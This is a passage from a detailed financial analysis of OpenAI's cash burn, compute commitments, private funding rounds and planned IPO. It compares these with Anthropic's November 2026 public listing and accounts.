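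In May the company had forecast a burn of $305 billion for the same years, so the burn forecast fell even though planned computing rose. Stan attributes this to partners paying for much of the construction. A partner such as Oracle, the software and cloud company, borrows money to build a data center, and OpenAI pays to use it over several years. This keeps the building cost out of OpenAI's cash flow at first, but OpenAI still has to cover it through later payments. The change could also reflect higher revenue forecasts, since OpenAI's forecast for 2030 rose from about $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July.

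#### What OpenAI has signed, and what it can put off

The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* rightly describes the revenue projections as aspirational, but it also describes the spending commitments as contractual, which is only partly true. OpenAI could not have cancelled $800 billion of binding contracts by giving investors a new target, so a good part of the original $1.4 trillion must have been plans or options it could decline.

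It has signed very large contracts all the same:

- Oracle is to supply about $300 billion of computing over five years. 鲍 and 张, in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, put OpenAI's agreements with Oracle at 6 gigawatts, a measure of how much electricity the data centers can draw, and most of that capacity is still in development.
- OpenAI has promised to spend a further $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the companies have not disclosed when.
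- An agreement with Amazon's cloud business runs for eight years and is worth $138 billion.
- Contracts with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, total about $22 billion.

These add up to about $710 billion. OpenAI may still not have signed for more than its $600 billion target, because the Amazon deal extends beyond 2030 and the Microsoft one may as well.

The cancellation terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much OpenAI would owe if it reduced its computing orders. The payment dates are probably more flexible than the total amounts. Cloud customers usually start paying when the capacity is ready, and on those terms a data center that opens a year late would delay OpenAI's payments by a year. Such delays are likely whether or not OpenAI wants them. Nvidia's chief executive has said that supply can meet only about 70% of demand, and Broadcom, which is helping to deploy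 the Jalapeño chip, has warned that land, power and buildings will determine how fast capacity arrives.

OpenAI would find it harder to postpone on purpose, because Oracle has strong reasons to hold it to the schedule. Oracle is borrowing heavily to build the data centers, and OpenAI's contract could be nearly half of the $638 billion in services that Oracle's customers have signed for but not yet received. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations for a data center project in Ohio. The guarantee protects the other parties if OpenAI can't pay, but it doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes.

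OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, warned colleagues that the company could struggle to pay for its future computing agreements if revenue growth didn't speed up, according to the Wall Street Journal report on the targets OpenAI missed early in 2026. Growth sped up in the third quarter, then stopped in the autumn.

### Investment ahead of demand, or a cost of every sale

OpenAI's supporters can describe its losses as an investment in research and computing that will earn money later, and argue that the company could cut spending once the business is big enough. Friar made a similar point in early December, when she said OpenAI earns revenue in order to put it into developing AI.

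The quarterly figures partly support her. Costs rose by about the same amount in the second and third quarters, although revenue grew by $1 billion in the second and $3.3 billion in the third. If costs simply followed sales, they would have risen much more in the third quarter. The gross margin is also positive, so an average dollar of sales costs less than a dollar to serve, and the margin has been rising.

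But even without research spending, OpenAI's 2025 accounts would still show an operating loss of $1.7 billion, because the $5.6 billion left after serving customers didn't cover marketing and administration. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply to win business customers, and 鲍 notes that the price war is squeezing its margins.

The bigger problem for the investment view is that models become outdated quickly. A factory may produce goods for twenty years, but Epoch AI counts GPT-5's life as August to December 2025. In those five months, OpenAI spent $4 billion of the $6 billion in revenue on inference and another $1 billion on staff pay, which left $1 billion for every other cost, including the research that had produced the model. GPT-6 Astra lost most of its price advantage within three weeks of its release. If customers leave whenever a rival has a better model, OpenAI has to keep paying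 for research to maintain its existing sales. That makes much of the research budget a running cost, even though it doesn't rise with each sale.

OpenAI's forecast for 2027 still has costs exceeding sales. If all its revenue arrives as cash, the company will spend about $80 billion in 2026, with $35 billion coming from customers and $45 billion from its reserves. In 2027 it expects to spend about $145 billion, with $105 billion coming from customers. Revenue would rise by $70 billion and spending by $65 billion, or 93 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. Some of the added spending may pay for computing that OpenAI will need in 2028. Still, the evidence so far fits a business that profits from serving its users but spends far more than that profit to stay competitive.

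### How long the money lasts

OpenAI's balance sheet stands at $130 billion, according to an unnamed source whom Forlini cited in Fortune on 4 December. That would last three and a quarter years at the $40 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2027, or just under three years at the 2026 rate of $45 billion.

The $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet may include assets it can't readily spend, such as servers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets, according to Zitron, and about $40 billion of that was cash and securities it could readily sell, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*. The same proportion of $130 billion would be about $104 billion, which is close to 杨's figure of more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. It's also possible that the $130 billion is all cash and that investors put in new money in the autumn. Fortune's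 source didn't specify, so $100 billion is the safer number to plan with.

Revenue could also fall short. If OpenAI earns a fifth less than it forecasts for 2027, it will take in $84 billion instead of $105 billion. The effect on its reserves depends on its costs. If fixed computing contracts and continued research keep costs as planned, the burn rises by the full $21 billion, to $61 billion. If OpenAI instead saves the cost of serving the missing customers, and its gross margin stays at the 39% of early 2026, the burn rises by only about $8 billion, to $48 billion.

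| Available cash | Revenue on forecast | A fifth short, serving costs fall | A fifth short, costs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | 39 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| $100 billion | 30 months | 25 months | 20 months |

Counting from early December 2026, the shortest of these runways ends in August 2028. Even in that case, OpenAI would have about $64 billion left at the end of June 2027, when the reported window for its IPO closes. It can therefore pay its bills until then, and for some time after, without selling shares to the public.

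All six figures assume that the burn stays at its 2027 level, but OpenAI plans for it to rise. If the July forecast of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 still holds, and OpenAI burns $85 billion of that in the first two years, it will burn an average of about $64 billion a year in the remaining three. On that schedule, if revenue meets its forecast, $130 billion would last until spring 2029 and $100 billion until late 2028. The July total may be too low, because OpenAI has greatly raised its estimate for 2026 since the start of the year. 鲍 reported in September that the company could use up the money from its March funding round as early as 2028.

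## How private investors fill the gap

OpenAI can burn tens of billions of dollars a year because private investors agreed in March 2026 to buy $122 billion of its new shares. The largest investors have since paid most of what they promised. Amazon's contract tied $35 billion to an IPO or another milestone, but Amazon had paid all of it by the end of July, so the delay doesn't affect that money. In a second round, in the autumn, OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had secured only about $11 billion, at a lower price.

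### How a loss-making company stays private

A private company can cover its losses by selling new shares to funds, other companies and wealthy people. Existing shareholders then own a smaller percentage, but they rarely object while the share price keeps rising, because their smaller stake in a much more valuable company is still worth more. OpenAI's valuation rose quickly. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, then $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The first group of buyers got about 4% of the company and the second about 13%.

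In very large deals, investors often pay in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would pay $10 billion first, and up to $30 billion more if OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early in 2026. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the reorganization, which it did in 2025.

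Investors in these rounds usually receive preferred stock. If the company is sold or shut down, holders of preferred stock normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. This protection makes a preferred share worth somewhat more than an ordinary one. But the headline valuation applies the preferred price to every share, so it tends to overstate what the company is worth.

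### The $122 billion round

OpenAI announced $110 billion of the round in late February and closed the full amount on 31 March, at $852 billion post-money. OpenAI (2026) called the total "committed capital", which means that investors had promised the money but had not necessarily paid it. At least $55 billion, or 45% of the round, was still to come from Amazon and SoftBank. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the three largest amounts:

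| Investor | Promised | Paid by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | All |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Probably at least part |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | All |
| Everyone else | $12 billion | Not itemised |

"Everyone else" includes Microsoft, dozens of investment firms and, for the first time, individuals, who invested more than $3 billion through their banks. Microsoft therefore invested at most about $9 billion. If it still owned 27% of OpenAI before the round, it would have needed to invest about $33 billion to keep that percentage. Its stake has probably fallen to 24% or less.

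OpenAI also expanded a credit line with a group of banks to about $4.7 billion and had not drawn on it when the round closed. The company expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, and the whole line would cover about six weeks at that rate.

#### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon paid $15 billion at the start and promised another $35 billion under a separate contract. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it liked, and had to buy whatever was left once OpenAI either reached a technological milestone or completed a US listing. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the commitment would lapse. Many reports said the $35 billion depended on the milestone or a listing, but Amazon could invest it without either.

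The contract covered 50,895,254 shares, or about $688 each. Amazon would pay the same price after a listing but would then receive ordinary shares of the kind the public could trade. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that the published contract leaves out the milestone's definition, and that several outlets guessed it was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match human reasoning across a wide range of tasks.

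According to GeekWire, OpenAI could send Amazon a notice after filing confidentially for an IPO, but Amazon would not have to pay until four weeks later or five business days after the S-1 became public, whichever was later. OpenAI filed confidentially in June but still hasn't published its S-1, so the filing alone could not force Amazon to pay.

Amazon invested the $35 billion anyway, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion in July, according to a 31 July filing cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason. The second-quarter payment looks voluntary, because if the obligation had been triggered, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares at once. The July payment could have been voluntary too, or OpenAI could have met the secret milestone.

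Moving the listing to 2027 does not delay any of Amazon's investment. If Amazon had waited for the IPO, the move would have delayed $35 billion, enough to cover more than ten months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027.

#### SoftBank and Nvidia

SoftBank agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, all at a $730 billion pre-money valuation. According to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), a listing could only have brought the last payment forward. SoftBank made that payment on schedule, which took its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

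SoftBank borrowed heavily to fund its investment in OpenAI. In March it arranged a $40 billion loan facility, mainly for its OpenAI shares, and drew $10 billion of it for the July payment. In September it sold $11.1 billion of bonds to fund the October payment. That was the largest high-yield corporate bond sale ever, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), which cites Reuters. High-yield bonds pay more interest because lenders see a greater risk of default. SoftBank has since repaid what it borrowed under the March facility and cancelled the rest, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which draws on SoftBank's November results.

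Nvidia's $30 billion is harder to trace. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) records $31 billion of net additions to its stakes in private companies in the six months to 26 July. That total could include the full payment, but it covers every private company Nvidia invested in.

Nvidia had probably paid at least part of its share by the end of September, based on a rough estimate of OpenAI's cash. OpenAI started 2026 with about $40 billion in cash and securities, and had burned roughly $31 billion by the end of September, assuming an even burn over the last three quarters of the year. The other investors were due to have paid it $82 billion by then. Without any money from Nvidia, OpenAI would have had about $91 billion left, but the reported figure was more than $100 billion.

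#### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Nvidia, which put up two-thirds of the round, also sell OpenAI computing power. Along with its investment, Amazon announced that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and the two companies expanded their cloud agreement. Some of Amazon's $50 billion will therefore come back to it as payments for cloud services.

OpenAI can spend the cash its suppliers invest on salaries as well as chips. But a supplier can accept a higher share price than an ordinary fund would, because it also profits from selling to OpenAI. The $852 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what investors with nothing to sell to OpenAI would pay, and OpenAI needed more of those investors in the autumn.

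### The autumn bridge round

The Financial Times reported on 15 September that OpenAI had held early talks about a funding round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, and that investors had made the first approach. A day later the New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of its latest models and growing demand for its coding tool, Codex. Dina's *An ill-advised moment to go public* (2026) collects these reports and adds one from Bloomberg, in which an unnamed person said the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. The money could also pay for more acquisitions.

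At $1.5 trillion, OpenAI was asking for about 76% more per share than in its last funding round, less than six months earlier, which had left it valued at $852 billion. Dina wrote that $1.5 trillion would roughly double the last valuation, but that overstates the increase because it uses the $730 billion valuation from before the round's new money was added.

By the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. People who spoke to Bloomberg said this was a bridge round "in place of an IPO" (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). One of them said the demand came from investors, who were drawn by OpenAI's fast revenue growth. Altman said in a television interview on 29 September that he thought investors would be "patient" about the IPO.

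Some investors objected to the price. On 22 October CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $150 billion lower than it had sought. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm. OpenAI wanted investors to sign by the end of the following week, according to Dina's *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (2026). It had talked to several Emirati funds, including MGX of Abu Dhabi, and to the asset manager BlackRock. It was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, so this round too may have combined investment with business deals.

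On 30 October, the day of the deadline, OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion and kept the valuation at $1.25 trillion. In early November it raised about $11 billion in a first close, where investors who are ready sign and others can still join later. Faisal recounts that on 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given the remaining investors more time and was finding it hard to raise the rest.

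OpenAI had raised $11 billion, which was 55% of its reduced target of $20 billion and 37% of the original one. At the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027, $11 billion would last a little over three months and $20 billion would last six, about the one or two quarters of extra time that Bloomberg's source mentioned in September.

### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

News reports disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money or post-money, but the evidence for pre-money is stronger. CNBC's sources said the figure did not include the new investment. Bloomberg's sources had said the same of the $1.4 trillion figure, and Bloomberg described the later change as a $150 billion cut, which makes sense only if both figures use the same basis. No report describes a change of basis when OpenAI reduced the size of the round.

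If the valuation is pre-money, a $20 billion round makes the company worth $1.27 trillion afterwards, and a fund that invests $1 billion gets 1 ÷ 1,270, or 0.0787%. If it is post-money, the same fund gets 1 ÷ 1,250, or 0.08%. On paper the difference is worth about $16 million. For all the new investors together, the stakes would be:

| Amount raised | Stake if pre-money | Stake if post-money |
|---|---|---|
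| $11 billion | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| $20 billion | 1.57% | 1.60% |
| $30 billion | 2.34% | 2.40% |

The distinction between pre-money and post-money valuations barely matters here because the round is so small compared with the company. It mattered a lot in March, when $122 billion bought 14.3% of OpenAI. If the $730 billion valuation had been post-money, the same investment would have bought 16.7%.

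### Why investors held back

Price was the most common objection. Even at $1.25 trillion, new investors had to pay about 47% more per share than the March investors had. OpenAI's revenue had grown faster than that, but reports in October put its annual run rate at $50 billion, rather than the $70 billion reported in September. At the lower figure, the original $1.4 trillion price was 28 times revenue instead of 20, and the cut to $1.25 trillion brought it down only to 25 times.

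Investors who read OpenAI's own documents already had the lower figure, so the correction can't have surprised everyone. They also had OpenAI's year-end forecast of at least $70 billion. The $1.25 trillion price looks more reasonable at about 18 times that forecast, but OpenAI had not yet grown that much by the end of November.

Investors' second worry was how much more money OpenAI would need. The company expects to keep burning cash for years, and every later sale of shares will reduce new investors' percentage. In a commentary on the round, the Financial Times ranked OpenAI's ability to raise cash just behind its valuation among investors' main concerns, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). A shortfall in one round can add to this worry, because investors who see others staying away have more reason to doubt that the company can raise the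 next.

One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. That covers only one adviser's clients, but it is a sharp change from March, when individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks. Existing investors also benefit from a higher valuation because it raises the value of the shares they already own. A shareholder with 1% of OpenAI gains about $4 billion on paper if the company's value goes from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, and a failed round could put that gain at risk. Coatue and MGX both bought shares in March, so their interest in the autumn round is weaker evidence for the price than a new investor's would be.

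The Financial Times also linked investors' caution to Anthropic's IPO, which priced at a lower valuation than first expected. The lower valuation could have hurt the last stage of OpenAI's fundraising, but it can't explain the cut from $30 billion to $20 billion, which OpenAI made almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg in both September and October. Its position is known mostly from how it presented the round to investors, which CNBC's sources described as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. In fundraising, "opportunistic" means that a company takes money because the terms are attractive, though it could manage without it. That description was fair in September, because investors had approached OpenAI first and the company had enough cash to last well beyond a 2027 listing.

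The idea that OpenAI was only taking advantage of good terms fits the later stages less well. A company doing that could have stopped when the price fell, or declared the round finished at $11 billion. OpenAI lowered the price and the target, then extended the deadline. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was short of cash, because the talks had been public since mid-September and abandoning the round would have shown every future IPO investor that the company couldn't get its price. The Financial Times thought it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

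### What a bridge round can and can't replace

A bridge round gives OpenAI more control than an IPO would. It can choose its investors, negotiate terms with each and combine the share sale with other business, such as the computing capacity it wants from the UAE. It can also keep its accounts private. After growth stalled in October, a listed OpenAI would have had to report the quarter's results publicly, and its share price could have fallen within minutes. Because it was private, it could keep the same asking price through November.

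But if investors won't buy at that price, a private company has to renegotiate or wait. An IPO reaches far more investors, and the banks can lower the price until the shares sell. After listing, the company can raise more money quickly at the market price. OpenAI could also pay for acquisitions with shares that the sellers could turn into cash.

An IPO would also do more for employees and early investors than a bridge round. Money raised in a bridge round normally goes to the company, and existing shares stay hard to sell.

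The bridge round also makes the IPO harder to price. Investors who bought in at a $1.25 trillion valuation will lose money on paper if OpenAI lists for less. Late investors in private companies sometimes negotiate extra shares to cover that risk, which dilutes the other shareholders. Even without such a deal, listing below the last private valuation would embarrass OpenAI, so it has a reason to wait if public investors value it at less than $1.25 trillion.

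## What Anthropic's listing showed

Anthropic's listing is the closest guide to what public investors would pay for OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest IPO on record, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation was 30% lower per dollar of revenue than the one OpenAI was seeking from private investors. By 4 December Anthropic's shares had risen 45%, which closed the gap.

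### From a confidential draft to the first trade

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June, a week before OpenAI announced that it had done the same. OpenAI may have submitted first, since investingLive reported that it did so on 22 May. The two companies' announcements were similar. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the filing gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, and that the offering would depend on market conditions.

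On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, still without a price or a number of shares, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. It then marketed the shares at $70 to $78 each. By 15 November investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Investors often order more than they want when they expect to get only part of their order, so real demand was smaller, but it was still strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares. Anthropic set the price at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day, 24 days after the S-1 became public.

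At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The Financial Times reported that over the summer investors had expected $2 trillion. Part of the shortfall came from a fall in the wider market. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, technology-heavy companies, had dropped 13% since early October, and the same drop would reduce $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion. The valuation was still far above the $965 billion from Anthropic's last private funding round, in May, and the new money raised in the listing accounts for less than a quarter of the increase.

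Trading has been volatile. The shares closed their first day up 17% (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), then fell below $83 within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). By 4 December, fifteen days after listing, they were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. That is about $120 a share, or roughly $2.16 trillion for the whole company, which is more than investors had hoped for in the summer.

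### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the amount raised run from $68 billion to $119.5 billion. They all use the $83 price but count different shares:

| What the figure counts | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The offering as first marketed | 825 million | $68.5 billion |
| The base offering, as finally sold | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares sold through the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
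| The whole IPO | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private sale to business partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Everything together | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. That is the size of the base offering, which Anthropic confirmed when it set the price. Anthropic had also given the banks 30 days to buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price. Banks usually sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the share price then rises, they use the option to get the shares they owe. If it falls, they can buy them on the market instead, which helps support the price. Anthropic's banks had used the whole option by 20 November, the second day of trading.

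Dina's total of just over $94 billion is easy to confuse with the final $93.5 billion. Dina's total, published before the final share count was known, combines the smaller offering with the private sale, which the final figure leaves out.

Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, and its co-founders received about $2 billion for their own shares. According to Anthropic's closing statement, the buyers in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft and Nvidia had also bought OpenAI shares in March. As with OpenAI's March round, suppliers have reasons to invest that an ordinary fund doesn't, but here they paid the same price as the public and bought only about a fifth of the shares.

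### Control and risks

People who bought Anthropic's shares got very little say in how the company is run. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The public can never outvote that company, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full document that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

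Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It told buyers that it would balance profits against the public good and asked them "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". OpenAI's foundation has similar power over OpenAI's business, and Anthropic's IPO suggests that such an arrangement need not deter investors.

The main financial risk in the S-1 also applies to OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has promised to pay for computing years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Its contracts with SpaceX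 are much looser, with a 90-day notice period, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read*.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter level. OpenAI's known contracts total about $710 billion, or nearly 18 years of its revenue. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different periods and have different terms, but OpenAI has clearly promised more relative to its sales.

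Mowshowitz also notes a risk specific to AI companies. Anthropic plans to use its models to speed up the development of better ones, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

### The two companies side by side

The S-1 gave investors detailed accounts of a company in the same business as OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, collected the figures for the first half of 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, those for the third quarter. Auditors check the annual accounts in an S-1. They don't normally audit the quarterly figures, but the company is legally liable for errors in them. OpenAI's figures for 2026 are all leaks. In billions of dollars:

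| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic's operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI's operating result | −9.3 | – | −13.5 |
| Anthropic's adjusted result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.6 |
| OpenAI's adjusted result | −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Both adjusted results exclude the cost of shares given to staff. Anthropic's third-quarter figure also excludes charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. The adjusted figures for Anthropic are approximate because they come from the profit margins it disclosed.

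OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter, but Anthropic overtook it in the second. By the end of September, Anthropic's revenue had reached $33.3 billion, against OpenAI's $22.4 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, almost the same as OpenAI's 49%. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which suggests that the price war hurt both companies.

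Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, almost $13 billion smaller than OpenAI's. Its revenue was $7 billion higher and its costs, at $17.5 billion, were $6 billion lower. So if OpenAI had matched Anthropic's revenue with no increase in its own costs, it would still have lost about $6.5 billion.

Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The donation matching added $2 billion in non-cash costs, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

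Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was the same kind of non-cash charge that increased OpenAI's net loss. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash flow for the six months at positive $3.9 billion, while OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion over the year.

#### Computing costs

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and 48% in the second quarter alone. In the first half of 2025 they had cost about twice its revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

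No equivalent figure for OpenAI in 2026 is public. In 2025, OpenAI booked $16.6 billion of Microsoft bills under research and cost of revenue, equal to 127% of its revenue. Most of that was probably for computing, and the total excludes other suppliers. OpenAI also pays to serve ChatGPT's free users.

The best argument OpenAI's supporters have is that Anthropic's recent history shows a loss of OpenAI's relative size can disappear quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion, or a loss of $1.84 for every dollar of sales. Within a year, it had a profitable quarter. OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

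Anthropic's loss disappeared because revenue grew much faster than computing costs. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Anthropic had committed to much of the capacity in advance, so its costs did not rise in proportion to sales. OpenAI has also committed to capacity in advance, but its revenue run rate stopped growing in the autumn, so those fixed costs keep its loss large.

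#### Customers

Anthropic earns its money from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. Rijo found no advertising business in the S-1 and no sign that the company plans one. Businesses are its strongest market, and many of them pay by use. This helps revenue rise quickly but lets customers cut their spending suddenly.

OpenAI's revenue is more mixed than Anthropic's, with consumer subscriptions and some advertising alongside its business sales. The subscriptions should make its sales steadier, but they also limit how fast sales can grow.

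### Gross and net sales

Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue comes from accounting. Anthropic counts the full amount of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors confirmed from the S-1. It lists the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. OpenAI has counted only its own 20% share of Microsoft's sales through its Azure cloud, but on its direct sales it counted the full amount before paying Microsoft a 20% share.

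The accounting method doesn't change the operating result. If a cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic has $80 left to pay for everything else, whether it reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or $80 of revenue. How the two companies account for cloud sales therefore can't explain any of the $13 billion gap between their operating losses.

Accounting can explain some of the gap in revenue. A source told Axios that net accounting would reduce the figure by 6% to 10%. That would put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $15.3 billion to $16 billion, still more than 50% higher than OpenAI's.

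Converting OpenAI's revenue to gross accounting instead could make a larger difference. In April Semafor cited a person familiar with the numbers who said this would add up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's run rate. If OpenAI kept 20 cents of every dollar, that implies partner sales of about $10 billion a year, of which it counted $2 billion. The estimate is old, and around the same time OpenAI stopped receiving money from Microsoft's Azure sales. Even an extra $8 billion would be well short of the $20 billion needed to raise September's run rate from $50 billion to $70 billion, which also weakens the accounting explanation for the higher figure.

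### What investors paid per dollar of revenue

Companies of different sizes can be compared by their multiples, meaning each company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Four times third-quarter revenue is a reasonable yearly figure for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it avoids run rates. That gives yearly revenue of $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic.

| | Value | Multiple as reported | Both net | Both gross |
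|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at its bridge-round price | $1.25 trillion | 31 | 31 | 26 |
| Anthropic at its offer price | $1.49 trillion | 22 | 23–24 | 22 |
| Anthropic on 4 December | $2.16 trillion | 32 | 34–35 | 32 |

OpenAI's multiple is 31 in this table, but it is 25 when calculated from the September run rate of $50 billion a year, because revenue was rising through the quarter. The net column reduces Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, and the gross column adds Semafor's $8 billion figure to OpenAI's revenue.

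At the offer price, Anthropic was cheaper than OpenAI by every measure. If public investors had valued OpenAI's revenue at the same multiple as Anthropic's, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion, barely more than its $852 billion valuation in March. At Anthropic's share price on 4 December, the same calculation gives about $1.27 trillion, almost exactly the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

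A revenue multiple ignores costs, so two companies with equal multiples aren't necessarily equally good value. Anthropic's buyers were paying 32 times revenue for a company close to breaking even, with enough cash to cover losses at their current rate for decades. A buyer of OpenAI at 31 times revenue gets a company whose losses exceed its revenue and which will probably have to sell more shares, reducing the buyer's percentage of the company. To justify the same multiple, OpenAI would need to grow faster than Anthropic or have a better chance of large profits later. Its 2027 forecast implies very fast growth, but its flat run rate in October and November doesn't support it.

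### Whether the listing hurt OpenAI

The case that it did rests partly on price. The Financial Times linked the slow end of OpenAI's bridge round to Anthropic's disappointing valuation, which made sense in the days around Anthropic's IPO. An investor could buy Anthropic at 22 times revenue or OpenAI at 31, and OpenAI had much larger losses.

The order of events limits how much this can explain. OpenAI cut the price of the round before Anthropic's S-1 was public. It cut the size four days after the S-1 appeared, but before Anthropic set its offer price. The S-1 could have contributed to the second cut, since it gave investors a rival's detailed accounts to compare with what OpenAI had told them, but no report says that it did. Anthropic's offer price could have affected only the money OpenAI still had to raise after the first $11 billion.

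Anthropic's shares have since risen to a higher multiple than OpenAI is asking. If Anthropic's low price was what kept investors away from OpenAI, the remaining $9 billion should now become easier to raise. If investors still hold back, the price comparison was not the main obstacle, and OpenAI's growth and cash burn are more likely reasons. On 4 December the recovery was too recent to show which explanation was right, and news of OpenAI's flat run rate came out the same day.

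Even with a higher Anthropic share price, OpenAI still faces a difficulty in raising money privately. Before November, investors had few ways outside private deals to buy a stake in a leading company that mainly develops AI models. Now anyone can buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day. OpenAI's private investors have to wait for a listing that the company has already postponed, so they should want a lower price. This discount would also make an IPO more attractive to OpenAI, because its public shares would be as easy to sell as Anthropic's.

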